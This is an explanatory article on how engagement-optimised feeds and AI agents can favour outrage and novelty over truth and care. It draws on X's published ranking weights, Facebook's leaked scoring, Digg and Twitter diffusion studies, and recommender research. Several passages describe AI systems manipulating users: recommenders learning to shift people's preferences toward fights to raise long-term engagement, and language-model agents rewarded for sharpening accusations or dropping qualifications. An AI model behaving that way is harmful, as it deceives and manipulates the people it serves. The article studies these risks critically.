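# Attention extraction by AI agents: how optimising for engagement favours novelty and outrage over truth and care

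## What is attention extraction, and where do AI agents come in?

Attention extraction means capturing people's attention for the benefit of whoever runs a system, whether or not it also benefits those people. The term applies mainly to social media feeds, where software chooses and orders posts for each user. It also applies to chatbots and other programs built on language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. Critics argue that tuning these systems to hold people's attention leads them to favour what is new or enraging over what is accurate or helpful.

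When someone on X (formerly Twitter) sees a post by a politician they cannot stand and writes an angry reply, the software records the reply, and similar posts appear in the person's "For You" feed, which X's software selects. Elon Musk, X's owner, conceded a version of this problem in 2024. In remarks quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk Reveals How X Algorithm Works*, he wrote that the software treated forwarding a post to friends as a strong sign of liking it and could not detect when the real reason was outrage.

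Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in real feeds in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they had 715 American users of X install a browser extension that collected their "For You" feed and the plain feed of accounts they followed. A language model labelled the posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme. The scheme treats values as standards for judging good and bad that people apply across situations (*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, 2025). The accounts people followed tended to match the values they professed, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among posts from those same accounts, the ones that X's software promoted correlated negatively with users' professed values, at −0.15.

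Replies may explain the gap. People tended to like and repost things that fitted their values (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but their replies showed almost no such correlation (−0.07 for Democrats, 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded interactions, but according to figures Twitter published in 2023, its software could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A few argumentative replies could therefore shift a person's feed away from what they care about.

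"Could" is the right word because the study is observational. Its data on participants' own behaviour cover 961 interactions by 149 people, and if the 6.8 per cent refers to those interactions, the argument about replies rests on about 65 of them. Epstein and colleagues say in the paper that the mechanism still needs a causal test. In an article for general readers that Stuff republished, three of them were bolder and called the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun". Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news piece, goes further and reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for likes and reposts. The researchers also did not measure anger, and it can't be inferred from the values that X's software promoted most, which were rule conformity, societal security and tradition, because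 a post about tradition may or may not anger its reader.

The most direct testimony about anger comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. After the study appeared, he wrote that the component predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts that draw responses by provoking anger), and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as adding that X had since given friends' posts a 15-fold boost in that component, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This is an insider's account, not a published measurement, but he seems unlikely to have invented it.

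### Scarce attention and the money in it

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described the scarcity of attention decades before social media feeds existed. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon (1971) argued that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information consumes the attention of the people who receive it. He compared this to a growing population of rabbits using up the supply of lettuce.

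Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces long extracts in which Simon argues that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He told friends to count the hours they spent reading the *New York Times* when working out what it cost them. He also proposed a test for any new computer or department, which is that it relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out.

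Simon wanted information systems to reduce the hours managers spent receiving information. A feed that picks fifty posts out of thousands also filters information, but a company funded by advertising gains when people spend more time on its feed. It offers something cheap or free to gather an audience, then sells advertisers the chance to appear in front of that audience. Newspapers and broadcasters did this long before the internet. Online platforms added a record of what each person looked at and did next, which let them adjust the product for each individual.

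Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that in the third quarter of 2026 it showed 10 per cent more advertisements than a year before, at an average price 14 per cent higher (Meta, 2026). Together, those increases imply growth of about 25 per cent, close to the 26 per cent rise in total revenue, to $64.6 billion. The number of people using its apps each day grew by only 3 per cent, to 3.64 billion, so each person saw roughly 7 per cent more advertisements on average, either because they stayed longer or because Meta showed them more in the same time. In August 2026 Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general in the United States, worth up to about $18.6 billion, to end litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health, though the settlement does not establish that feeds caused the harm.

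Chatbots now earn money from advertising too. In August 2026 OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, less than 200 days after the ads launched. By late October the company was extending them to 89 countries, on the free and cheapest plans only, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. That revenue is still small for the industry, since Meta takes in $1 billion in about a day and a half. Advertising gives OpenAI more reason than a flat-price subscription does to tune the chatbot's answers to prolong conversations, but it does not prove that anyone does so.

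### Engagement, proxies and loops

Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent, that a company uses as a measure of interest. "Engagement is easy to measure," Epstein told Stanford HAI, but interest is not. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about and can differ from it. Michael Bernstein, senior author of the study of X, pointed out that people respond to some posts because they agree and to others because they are angry, and platforms treat both responses as a wish for more.

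Companies sometimes replace a bad proxy with a better one. YouTube ranked videos largely by clicks until 2012, then switched to watch time because people were clicking on videos and abandoning them. Watch time helps distinguish videos that people finish from those with misleading thumbnails, but it is still a proxy, since it doesn't measure whether viewers regret the time they spent watching.

An optimisation loop is a cycle in which a system acts, measures the response, and adjusts to get more of it. In a feed, the software predicts what a user will react to, shows it, logs the reaction, and updates its predictions before the next visit. People can run these loops too, as a columnist does by checking which posts did well and writing more like them. When the feed runs its own loop at the same time, the columnist and the feed adjust to each other.

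Amplification is the extra exposure a post gets compared with a stated baseline. If 100 people would have seen a post in a feed sorted by time and 150 saw it in the ranked feed, ranking amplified it by 50%. The baseline is the difficult part. Researchers often use a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based timeline with a chronological one. A later experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X, published in *Nature* and covered in Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), made the same comparison. Epstein and colleagues instead examined which posts from followed accounts appeared in "For You", so their measure leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

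None of these baselines is neutral. A chronological feed favours people who post often or just before the reader opens the app. Its posts also come from writers who may have learned what the ranked feed rewards, so comparing the two feeds can miss part of ranking's influence. Users' reposts can also spread a post widely without any ranking. A claim that a platform amplifies something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the baseline.

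Critics say that truth and care lose out in these loops. Truth here means that the claims in the posts that spread are correct, whatever their writers believe. Care means attention that serves the needs of the people concerned, which is narrower than its meaning in moral philosophy. An example is a feed putting a friend's request for help where someone will see it in time. Truth and care need separate evidence, because a post can be accurate but useless to its readers, or kind but false. The study of X offers only indirect evidence about care. It found that the ranking demoted posts expressing the value of caring, but a post that praises caring may help nobody, while a dry notice about clinic opening hours may help many people. The study did not check whether any post was true.

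### Routing, making, reacting

An AI system can take part in all this by routing content, by making it, or by reacting to it.

Routing means deciding which existing posts reach whom, which is what ranking systems do. They choose among posts that other people wrote, so they cannot create an enraging post, but they can make one person's worst moment the first thing thousands of others see in the morning.

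A language model that drafts posts, advertisements or answers can write new content, whereas a ranking system can only choose from what already exists. If the model's developers reward the drafts that draw the biggest response, the reward influences the wording itself. The model can sharpen an accusation or drop a qualification to draw a bigger response.

Reacting covers replying, voting, and reading on someone's behalf. Ranking systems count replies and votes, so a program that produces them can change what people see without holding anyone's attention. These counts also become a worse proxy for human interest, because a program's like doesn't reflect any. Reading for someone could instead save attention. By Simon's test, the program helps if it passes on less information than it takes in.

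The last two roles involve AI agents. An AI agent is a language-model system that takes actions such as posting, replying, voting or selecting to pursue a goal, without step-by-step instruction. The owner of a small shop might ask one to build a following and let it decide what to post, whom to answer and when. Advertisers have started to take an interest. CNA reported that OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected companies in the United States in September 2026.

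A conventional ranking system is not an agent in this sense. It receives a batch of posts and a user's history, returns scores, and stops. It writes nothing and makes no plan, and it cannot try another route to its goal when the first one fails. (An older usage in computer science gives the name "agent" to any program that takes in information and selects an action. By that standard a feed would qualify, and so would a thermostat.)

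The distinction matters because most of the firm evidence about engagement concerns ranking systems and human users, and it does not automatically carry over to agents, though part of it should. If people reply more readily to posts that anger them, that tendency will affect any system that pursues replies, but how each system adapts to it is a separate question. A ranking system updates on the logged behaviour of millions of users. A language model brings habits from its earlier training, some of which may persist even when the reward favours other behaviour, and ordinary conversations do not change the underlying model. Most experiments on agents have also used simulated audiences, which may react differently from real ones. Conversely, a finding that agents drift towards provocation in a simulation would not show that any existing feed does.

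### The claim

The core argument about attention extraction is that a feedback loop that rewards content for spreading will reinforce whatever spreads best, even if nobody involved intends to mislead anyone.

A small difference in response rates can be enough for angry posts to take over a feed. In an invented example, a feed starts with equal numbers of calm and angry posts. Five per cent of viewers respond to a calm post and six per cent to an angry one. After each round, the software divides the space in the feed in proportion to the responses each kind received. If angry posts fill a share *p* of the feed in one round, their share in the next is 6*p* / (6*p* + 5(1 − *p*)). The ratio of angry to calm posts therefore grows by a factor of 6/5 every round. After ten rounds it is about 6.2 to 1, and angry posts fill 86 per cent of the feed. The formula doesn't refer to anger, so calm posts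 would take over just as fast if the two response rates were swapped.

Unlike the loop in the example, real loops can weaken because audiences tire of things, users leave, and companies add penalties or change the weights, as Bier says X did. His account also shows the limits of describing an effect as having "no intention" behind it. He says the company knew what angry replies were doing to people's feeds before it changed the setting, so the effect was unplanned but continued for a time with the company's knowledge.

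The claim that optimising for engagement favours novelty and outrage over truth and care depends on two conditions that the arithmetic alone can't establish. New and enraging material has to draw more response than accurate or helpful material, by enough to persist despite the forces that slow the loop, and the system has to weight that response above whatever else it measures. If careful, accurate posts drew the most replies, the same loop would fill feeds with them.

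## How does an engagement-ranked feed decide what people see?

X has published enough of its code to show how a prediction that someone will reply to a post affects where the post appears in their feed. The company released part of its recommendation code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and updated it in September 2025. It published a rewritten version in January 2026 and expanded it in August. The releases show some of what X rewards, but large parts of the system remain private.

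### From thousands of posts to one feed

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen, traced a single post through the 2025 code. The post is a paying subscriber's reply, and it is a candidate for the feed of someone who doesn't follow that subscriber.

When a viewer opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the viewer follows. Posts by strangers, including replies, come through about 35 other sources, which find them using records of people's interests and interactions. A post that none of these sources retrieves is never ranked, even if it might have ranked highly.

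Filters then remove duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old and posts the viewer has already seen. The software adds information to each remaining post, including whether the writer is a subscriber and how closely the post matches the viewer's interests. A model called Navi uses this information to estimate the probability of each of 15 actions the viewer might take, such as liking the post or replying to it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get the post's score.

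With the code's default settings, the reply loses a quarter of its score for coming from a stranger and a quarter of the remainder for being a reply, which leaves 56.25 per cent of the original score. Optional filters can then remove posts that Grok, X's language model, has labelled as spam, gore, adult content or violence. Finally, the software mixes the ranked posts with advertisements, suggested accounts and other inserts.

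The 2026 version works in much the same order but with different components. Thunder fetches recent posts from followed accounts, while Phoenix finds posts by strangers and ranks the whole pool. X describes Phoenix as a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) adapted from an early version of Grok. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent and partly AI-assisted reading of the August code, the system gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares that replace any posts that safety checks remove after ranking.

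Some of the later steps limit the effect of a high score. If several of the posts being ranked are by one writer, the second keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent. Another step ranks posts lower if they closely resemble others. The software can also lift one little-seen post by a writer with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place.

### The score

The basic calculation has stayed the same since 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls it the standard kind that most major platforms use. For a given viewer and post,

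score = Σ *w*ₐ × P(*a*)

where *a* runs over the possible actions, P(*a*) is the predicted probability that this viewer will take that action, and *w*ₐ is the weight the company gives it. A model learns the probabilities from past behaviour. People at the company choose the weights.

In an invented example, a viewer has a 0.05 probability of liking a careful post and a 0.002 probability of replying to it. For a provocation, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27, the scores are:

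- careful post: 0.05 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.104
- provocation: 0.02 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.29

The provocation scores almost three times as high as the careful post. If a reply also has a weight of 1, the careful post ranks first, with 0.052 to the provocation's 0.03. The two posts tie when the reply weight *w* is 3.75, because 0.05 + 0.002*w* then equals 0.02 + 0.01*w*, and the provocation ranks first at any higher weight.

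A score almost three times as high doesn't necessarily bring three times as many readers. Narayanan makes this point about Twitter's 2023 boost for paying subscribers, which multiplied their scores by two to four. Their reach could grow by more or less than that, depending on the user and the post, and only the company could measure it. A tiny lead in score can matter a great deal when it decides whether a post appears in a feed at all, but very little between posts that would both appear anyway.

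### What X has rewarded since 2023

The reply weight of 27 comes from the 2023 release. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the raw weights as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, or 150 times that of a like. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, reported these figures from a separate explanatory file, because Twitter kept its weights outside the code so that staff could adjust them often. (Messing equates a reply with 27 retweets, but a retweet had twice the weight of a like, so the correct figure is 13.5.)

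X redacted the weights from the version of its algorithm that it published in January 2026, according to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm*. It restored them on 13 August. Antipov's Russian-language report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like", 2026) lists the main weights.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 |
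| Reply | 5 |
| Quoting the post | 5 |
| Sending it in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing it in another way | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Following an outside link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

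The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. A report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a large weight it would hardly affect the score. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day X's developers added a note explaining why that is wrong.

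The same caution applies to replies. A reply now has 10 times the weight of a like, down from 27, but people reply to posts much less often than they like them. The older and newer versions also predict different sets of actions, so the lower weight doesn't by itself show that replies have lost influence.

With the August weights, the careful post in the example still scores lower on likes and replies, at 0.035 against 0.06 for the provocation. Negative feedback could close the gap. The scores would be equal if the model predicted about a 1 in 1,700 chance of a "not interested" click on the provocation and no chance of one on the careful post. A 1 in 9,400 chance of a report would have the same effect. Viewers who use these buttons therefore have more influence over their own feeds than the rarity of the clicks suggests, provided the model learns to predict those clicks.

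X also rewards time spent looking at a post. In 2023 Narayanan was glad that Twitter's formula appeared to omit this signal, because he thought the signal promoted "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code gives each predicted second a weight of 0.004. Ten predicted seconds would add 0.04 to the careful post's score, more than its likes and replies together. The comparison is rough because the model may scale its predictions of viewing time, which would change how much each second adds.

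X has also raised the reply weight for friends' posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that, in the published settings, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is neither a reply nor a repost. The resulting weight of 20 is four times the usual value, although Bier, X's former head of product, described the change as a 15-fold boost.

Under this rule, a friend's careful post in the example would score 0.065, ahead of a stranger's provocation at 0.045 after the discount for strangers. But a friend's provocation would score 0.21. If most ragebait comes from strangers, the change may well cut it, as Bier claims it did. Among friends' posts, though, it gives the ones that draw replies a bigger advantage.

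### What the published code leaves out

Published code can name a component without showing what it does. Bekavac and Mayer tried to measure how often that happens in X's 2025 release, which has about 615,000 lines. They used the company's public statements to choose what to inspect, then started at the code that assembles the feed and worked backwards. For each component, they checked that the live feed could reach it, traced its inputs to their origin, and recorded a "dead end" wherever running code depended on something missing from the release. They used Claude models to help trace references and verified the resulting claims themselves.

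The release still contains 2023 code that the 2025 feed no longer uses. This code refers to 36 settings that X has since deleted, including the 17 engagement weights of the 2023 ranking system. Without the check of whether the live feed could reach each component, an auditor could have mistaken these deleted settings for hidden ones.

Bekavac and Mayer then sorted components into four tiers of inspectability:

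- **Fully inspectable:** the release contains both the rule and its values. The 48-hour age limit is an example.
- **Parameter-dependent:** the rule is visible, but X sets the values elsewhere. Readers can see that the code discounts strangers' posts, for instance, but X can override the default of 0.75.
- **Interface only:** the code calls a service or model whose workings are missing.
- **Opaque:** the code mentions a component by name and reveals nothing else about it.

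They found 13 dead ends.

| What the feed depends on | What the release lacks | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Navi, the default ranking model | The model, its inputs and learned weights | Interface only |
| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model | The model and definitions of the actions it predicts | Interface only |
| Scores for similarity of interests | The services that supply them | Interface only |
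| Accounts' reputation scores | Settings and data for the calculation | Parameter-dependent |
| Grok's labels for posts | The prompts and the model | Interface only |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | The full set of labels, including political ones | Opaque |
| Grok's topic categories | The codes that identify each topic | Interface only |
| List of "evergreen" posts | Whatever selects the posts | Opaque |
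| Index of "evergreen" videos | The process that fills it | Interface only |
| Gold, grey and older verification badges | The system that assigns them | Opaque |
| Video carousel in "For You" | The entire product | Opaque |
| The 30 ranking weights | The values X uses | Parameter-dependent |
| Switches for Grok, Phoenix and other features | Whether X has turned them on | Parameter-dependent |

All 30 ranking weights default to zero in this release, so a reader could see which actions the system predicts but not which ones it rewards. The release also doesn't show whether posts by paying subscribers score higher because of their status. The explicit 2023 boosts for subscribers no longer run, but the ranking model still receives each author's subscriber status.

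Grok makes the system harder to inspect. When X switches this layer on, Grok attaches 13 labels to each post, including whether it is spam or low quality and a score for "slop". Filters and the ranking model can use these labels, but the release doesn't define any of them. If Grok marks a legitimate post as spam, outsiders can see the filter that removes it but not why Grok labelled it spam.

One of Grok's labels marks a post as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is for measurement only, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it for ranking. But if another setting is turned on, the system records how many posts of each leaning it showed each user. It's unclear from the release whether any private part of X uses those counts.

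Publishing Grok's instructions and internal weights would help auditors, but it wouldn't let them reproduce every decision. The system labels a post once and stores the label. Running the same model on the same post later may produce a different label, so auditors would also need the stored ones.

Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the rewritten code from 2026 because they had begun before X released it, and X's help pages still pointed to the older version. The August release fills some of the gaps they describe, since it includes the weights and the code for training and running Phoenix. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026), Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run the ranking model themselves. But Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*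 (2026) reports that X withheld the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers could exploit them. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code matches what runs on X's servers.

Even complete and honest code would leave out the training data, which matters more. Narayanan argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets, because the data contains the patterns in users' behaviour. Approved researchers may be able to request some of the missing material under European law. Experiments are needed to find out how the ranking affects people.

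### Facebook's experiment with comments and anger

Facebook never published its ranking weights, but leaked documents show what happened inside the company after it changed them. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversations among friends and family, over passive viewing. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but the company wanted more of the kind of engagement it considered healthier.

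Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* described the new scoring in 2021, using the leaked documents. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, whether the comment came from a worried friend or a furious stranger. Facebook's researchers later warned that the change was rewarding outrage, and some European political parties told the company that the change had pushed them towards more negative posts.

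Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* in 2021 that in 2017 Facebook began giving emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. In 2019 its data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight of the anger reaction several times, then cut it to zero in September 2020. Company researchers found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and that their overall activity did not fall.

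That last result suggests that a platform can stop rewarding one sign of anger without losing much. However, it comes from internal research that journalists have seen but outsiders can't repeat. After the change, anger could still raise a post's score in other ways, such as by prompting people to comment.

### How a small advantage grows

Early responses to a post on X can raise its later score. Messing explains that when a post is new, the model has to rely on its text, its author and the author's network. As responses arrive, they come to dominate the predictions. If a provocative post gets quick replies from its first readers, the model therefore predicts that the next readers are more likely to reply, and the software shows the post to more people.

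The same thing can happen to a whole type of post, as in the earlier example of calm and angry posts, where angry posts made up half of the feed from the start. If provocations start as only 10 per cent but have the same 1.2-fold advantage in each round, their share after *n* rounds is

1.2ⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + 9)

The share reaches about 41 per cent after ten rounds and passes half in the thirteenth. A small starting share delays the takeover by several rounds but does not prevent it.

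This result depends heavily on the advantage staying at 1.2. If the extra 20 per cent shrinks by a fifth each round because the novelty fades, provocations reach only about 21 per cent of the feed after ten rounds and never exceed 23 per cent. The simple model also leaves out saturation. Someone who has already argued with three strangers this morning may not reply to a fourth provocation, even one they would have answered on its own. X's penalties for repeated authors and similar posts also slow the spread of provocations.

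Users can also leave, which can mislead the company. Suppose half of a feed's users never respond to provocations and eventually quit because of them. The response rate then doubles, even though the remaining users respond no more often than before. If the company tracked only responses per user, it would count this as success.

### Learning from its own choices

The ranking model learns from how people responded to earlier posts, but earlier rankings determined which posts they saw. If the model underestimates someone's interest in gardening, it will show them few gardening posts and collect little evidence of its mistake. Someone who has replied to several political arguments will see more of them, and their record will then contain more political replies. The model may predict their behaviour in that feed very accurately and still predict poorly how they would behave in a different one.

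A platform can reduce the problem by showing some posts partly to find out how people respond. X does a little of this when it boosts little-seen posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also describes an option, switched off by default, that tries out such posts more systematically. The company loses some engagement in the short run by exploring, because nobody will want some of the posts it tries.

Protecting a feed from manipulation can make the model depend even more on its own past rankings. According to Antipov, X counts negative feedback for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. This stops a group from sharing a post's link in a chat and reporting the post together to bury it. It also means that negative feedback from people who were never shown the post in their home feed doesn't affect its ranking.

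### When changing the user pays

A ranking system that learns from its own choices can form a distorted picture of a person even if it has no incentive to change them. It gains that incentive when its reward depends on responses over a long period. In another invented example, a user responds to 5 per cent of local news posts and 4 per cent of political fights. Her response rate for local news stays the same, but each week of fights raises her response rate for fights by half a percentage point. A system that maximises only this week's responses shows her local news. At 100 posts a week for ten weeks, however, local news brings 50 responses and fights bring 62.5. A system that maximises the ten-week total shows her the fights, because they make her more likely to respond.

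Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this incentive in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, a title that refers to an algorithm changing the data it will later receive. In their test, one action gave more reward immediately, while the other gave less but made the next round more rewarding. A learner that ignores its effect on the future should choose the first. The researchers then added an outer loop that compared several learners over time and replaced the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones. Some of the resulting learners began to give up immediate reward to improve their own future conditions. In a simulated recommendation system, strong versions of this outer loop also raised performance by changing the users.

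Their result suggests that an engineer can't rule out the problem by training each model only on immediate responses. Companies run outer loops of their own. Messing notes that Twitter fed its measurements into an experimentation platform, which it had used at least in the past to help decide whether to release new features. If a company keeps whichever version of its ranking produces the most engagement over several weeks, it may select one that changes its users, even though each competing model was trained only on immediate responses. Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating learners among different groups of users so that a learner doesn't benefit from the changes it causes, and this worked in their tests.

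In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to detect harmful shifts in users' preferences before a recommender goes live. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then penalised recommenders for moving preferences outside a range they defined as safe, such as the changes that would have happened without the recommender. In simulation, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

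Choosing the safe range is the hardest part of this proposal. A person who discovers jazz through a recommendation has also changed her preferences, and few people would object. Also, nobody can directly observe how someone would have developed without the system, a problem similar to the missing baseline in studies of amplification.

Both papers simulate users whose preferences follow rules that the researchers wrote. They show that a system can gain by changing users' preferences under those rules, but not that a real feed does so. None of the weights that Antipov lists for X rewards a post for bringing the viewer back next week. If X's ranking is under pressure to change its users, that pressure more likely comes from how the company chooses between versions of the ranking.

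## Why do novelty and outrage hold attention?

Most evidence that people respond more to new or enraging posts comes from old records of Digg, Twitter and Facebook. Researchers can count the votes and shares in these records, but they usually can't tell who read a post and ignored it, or why others shared it.

### How quickly a story goes stale

Digg was a news site where users submitted links and voted for the ones they liked. Stories that collected enough votes quickly enough moved to the front page. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, tracked 1,110 of these stories minute by minute for a day. In their model, a story gains votes faster as more people learn about it, but fading novelty slows this growth:

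*N*ₜ = (1 + *r*ₜ*X*ₜ) × *N*ₜ₋₁

Here *N*ₜ is the number of votes after *t* minutes, *X*ₜ is a random growth rate, and *r*ₜ is a novelty factor that starts at 1 and falls towards zero. The factor dropped below 0.03 after three hours, roughly following the curve e^(−0.4*t*^0.4), which falls steeply and then flattens out. Wu and Huberman put the half-life at 69 minutes, meaning that half of the area under the curve comes before that point. By then the curve has fallen to about 11 per cent of its starting height.

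A site that depends on attention gains from a constant supply of new stories. According to the fitted curve, a story that stays in one spot for ten hours provides as much novelty as it would in 31 minutes if its novelty never faded. Ten equally appealing stories, shown for an hour each, provide about 153 minutes' worth.

Whether it is better to put the newest or the most popular stories first also depends on how fast stories go stale. Wu and Huberman (2008), in *Popularity, Novelty and Attention*, found this using a simulator with decay rates measured on Digg. A third method, which favoured the stories expected to draw the most clicks in the next few minutes, fell short of the best result in most cases.

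Wu and Huberman calculated the novelty factor from the slowdown in votes, so it also includes anything else that slows voting. Stories on Digg lost their prominent position as newer ones arrived, usually within one to two hours, which is about the same as the half-life. *Attention and Visibility in an Information Rich World* (2013) tested both explanations and attributed the falling response to lost visibility. It found no sign that links on Twitter became less appealing with age once visibility was taken into account. The Digg data supported the same conclusion less clearly, because they covered only the period before a story reached the front page.

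If new posts get more attention mainly because they are easier to see, people may still respond to an old post that the software keeps near the top. Much of the apparent preference for new posts would then come from how sites arrange them.

### False news on Twitter

Novelty can also mean that a post differs from what its readers usually see. In *The Spread of True and False News Online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) tested whether this helps explain why false stories spread. They took rumours that six fact-checking organisations had investigated and found tweets about them by looking for replies that linked to a fact-check. This gave them about 126,000 "cascades", each made up of an original tweet and its retweets. According to Science News Explores' *On Twitter, fake news has greater allure than truth does*, the cascades covered about 2,400 stories and involved about 3 million people between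 2006 and 2017.

True stories on Twitter rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of retweet chains carrying false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Popular accounts didn't explain the gap, because people who spread false stories tended to have fewer followers. After controlling for differences such as follower count, activity and account age, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that false stories were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than true ones.

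To measure novelty, they sampled about 25,000 tweets that some 5,000 users had been exposed to in the 60 days before they retweeted a rumour. A statistical model described each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. The researchers then calculated how far the rumour's mixture was from the mixtures in the earlier tweets. One of their three measures was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

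where *p*ᵢ is topic *i*'s share of one mixture and *q*ᵢ is its share of the other. If a feed is 90 per cent sport and 10 per cent politics, a rumour with the same mixture scores zero, while one with the proportions reversed scores about 1.76. False rumours were more novel than true ones on all three measures.

Distance between topics measures surprise only crudely. By that measure, a false report that a team's captain had died would be ordinary in a sports fan's feed, while a dull notice about drainage would be very novel. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore also compared the emotional words in people's replies. Replies to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust, and replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. This supports the novelty explanation, but the researchers said they could not show that novelty caused the retweets.

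They also checked whether bots (automated accounts) were responsible. They ran the analysis with and without the accounts that a detection program identified as bots. The bots sped up true and false stories about equally, so the gap between the two came from people. These were the bots of 2006 to 2017, before language models could hold a conversation, so the result is weak evidence about AI agents.

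The biggest weakness is the sample. Fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking, and most accurate news never becomes a rumour. To test whether the fact-checkers' selection affected the results, three students independently checked a second set of 13,240 cascades about rumours that the fact-checking organisations had not investigated. The results were nearly identical, but these were still rumours, so neither sample shows how false claims compare with ordinary news.

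### What survives a fairer comparison

In the four years after the study's publication, about 5,000 academic papers cited it and more than 500 news outlets mentioned it, according to Engber (2022), in *I Shared Fake News About a Fake-News Study*. Many people remember its claim that falsehood travels "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly than the truth". These four differences may all have one cause.

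In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) pointed out that large cascades are usually deeper and broader than small ones, whatever they are about. When they compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape largely disappeared. A false story was more likely than a true one to reach 100 people, but the false and true stories that did reach 100 people had spread in much the same way.

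In a simple model, each person who shares a story leads an average of *R* others to share it. If *R* is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − *R*) people, and the expected number of people ten steps from the start is *R*¹⁰.

| | *R* = 0.8 | *R* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of cascade | 5 | 10 |
| Expected number of people at the tenth step | 0.11 | 0.35 |

Raising *R* by an eighth doubles the average size and more than triples the expected number of people at the tenth step. The second story looks much "deeper", although both spread by the same process.

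After matching for size, Juul and Ugander found no difference in shape between true and false news. They did find such differences among videos, images, news and petitions, so their method can detect them. True and false news therefore seem to differ mainly in how infectious they are.

The result matters for policy. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander said that restraining accounts with many followers, or flagging stories that had passed through long chains of shares, would slow true and false news equally. He preferred to make false stories less infectious, for example by prompting people to consider whether a story is accurate before sharing it.

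The finding that false cascades are larger is also the more reliable one, because size is easier to measure. Researchers can count the people who retweeted something without reconstructing the chain of who retweeted whom. Twitter's data typically link every retweet to the original poster and omit the steps in between, so researchers have to infer that chain, and *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade.

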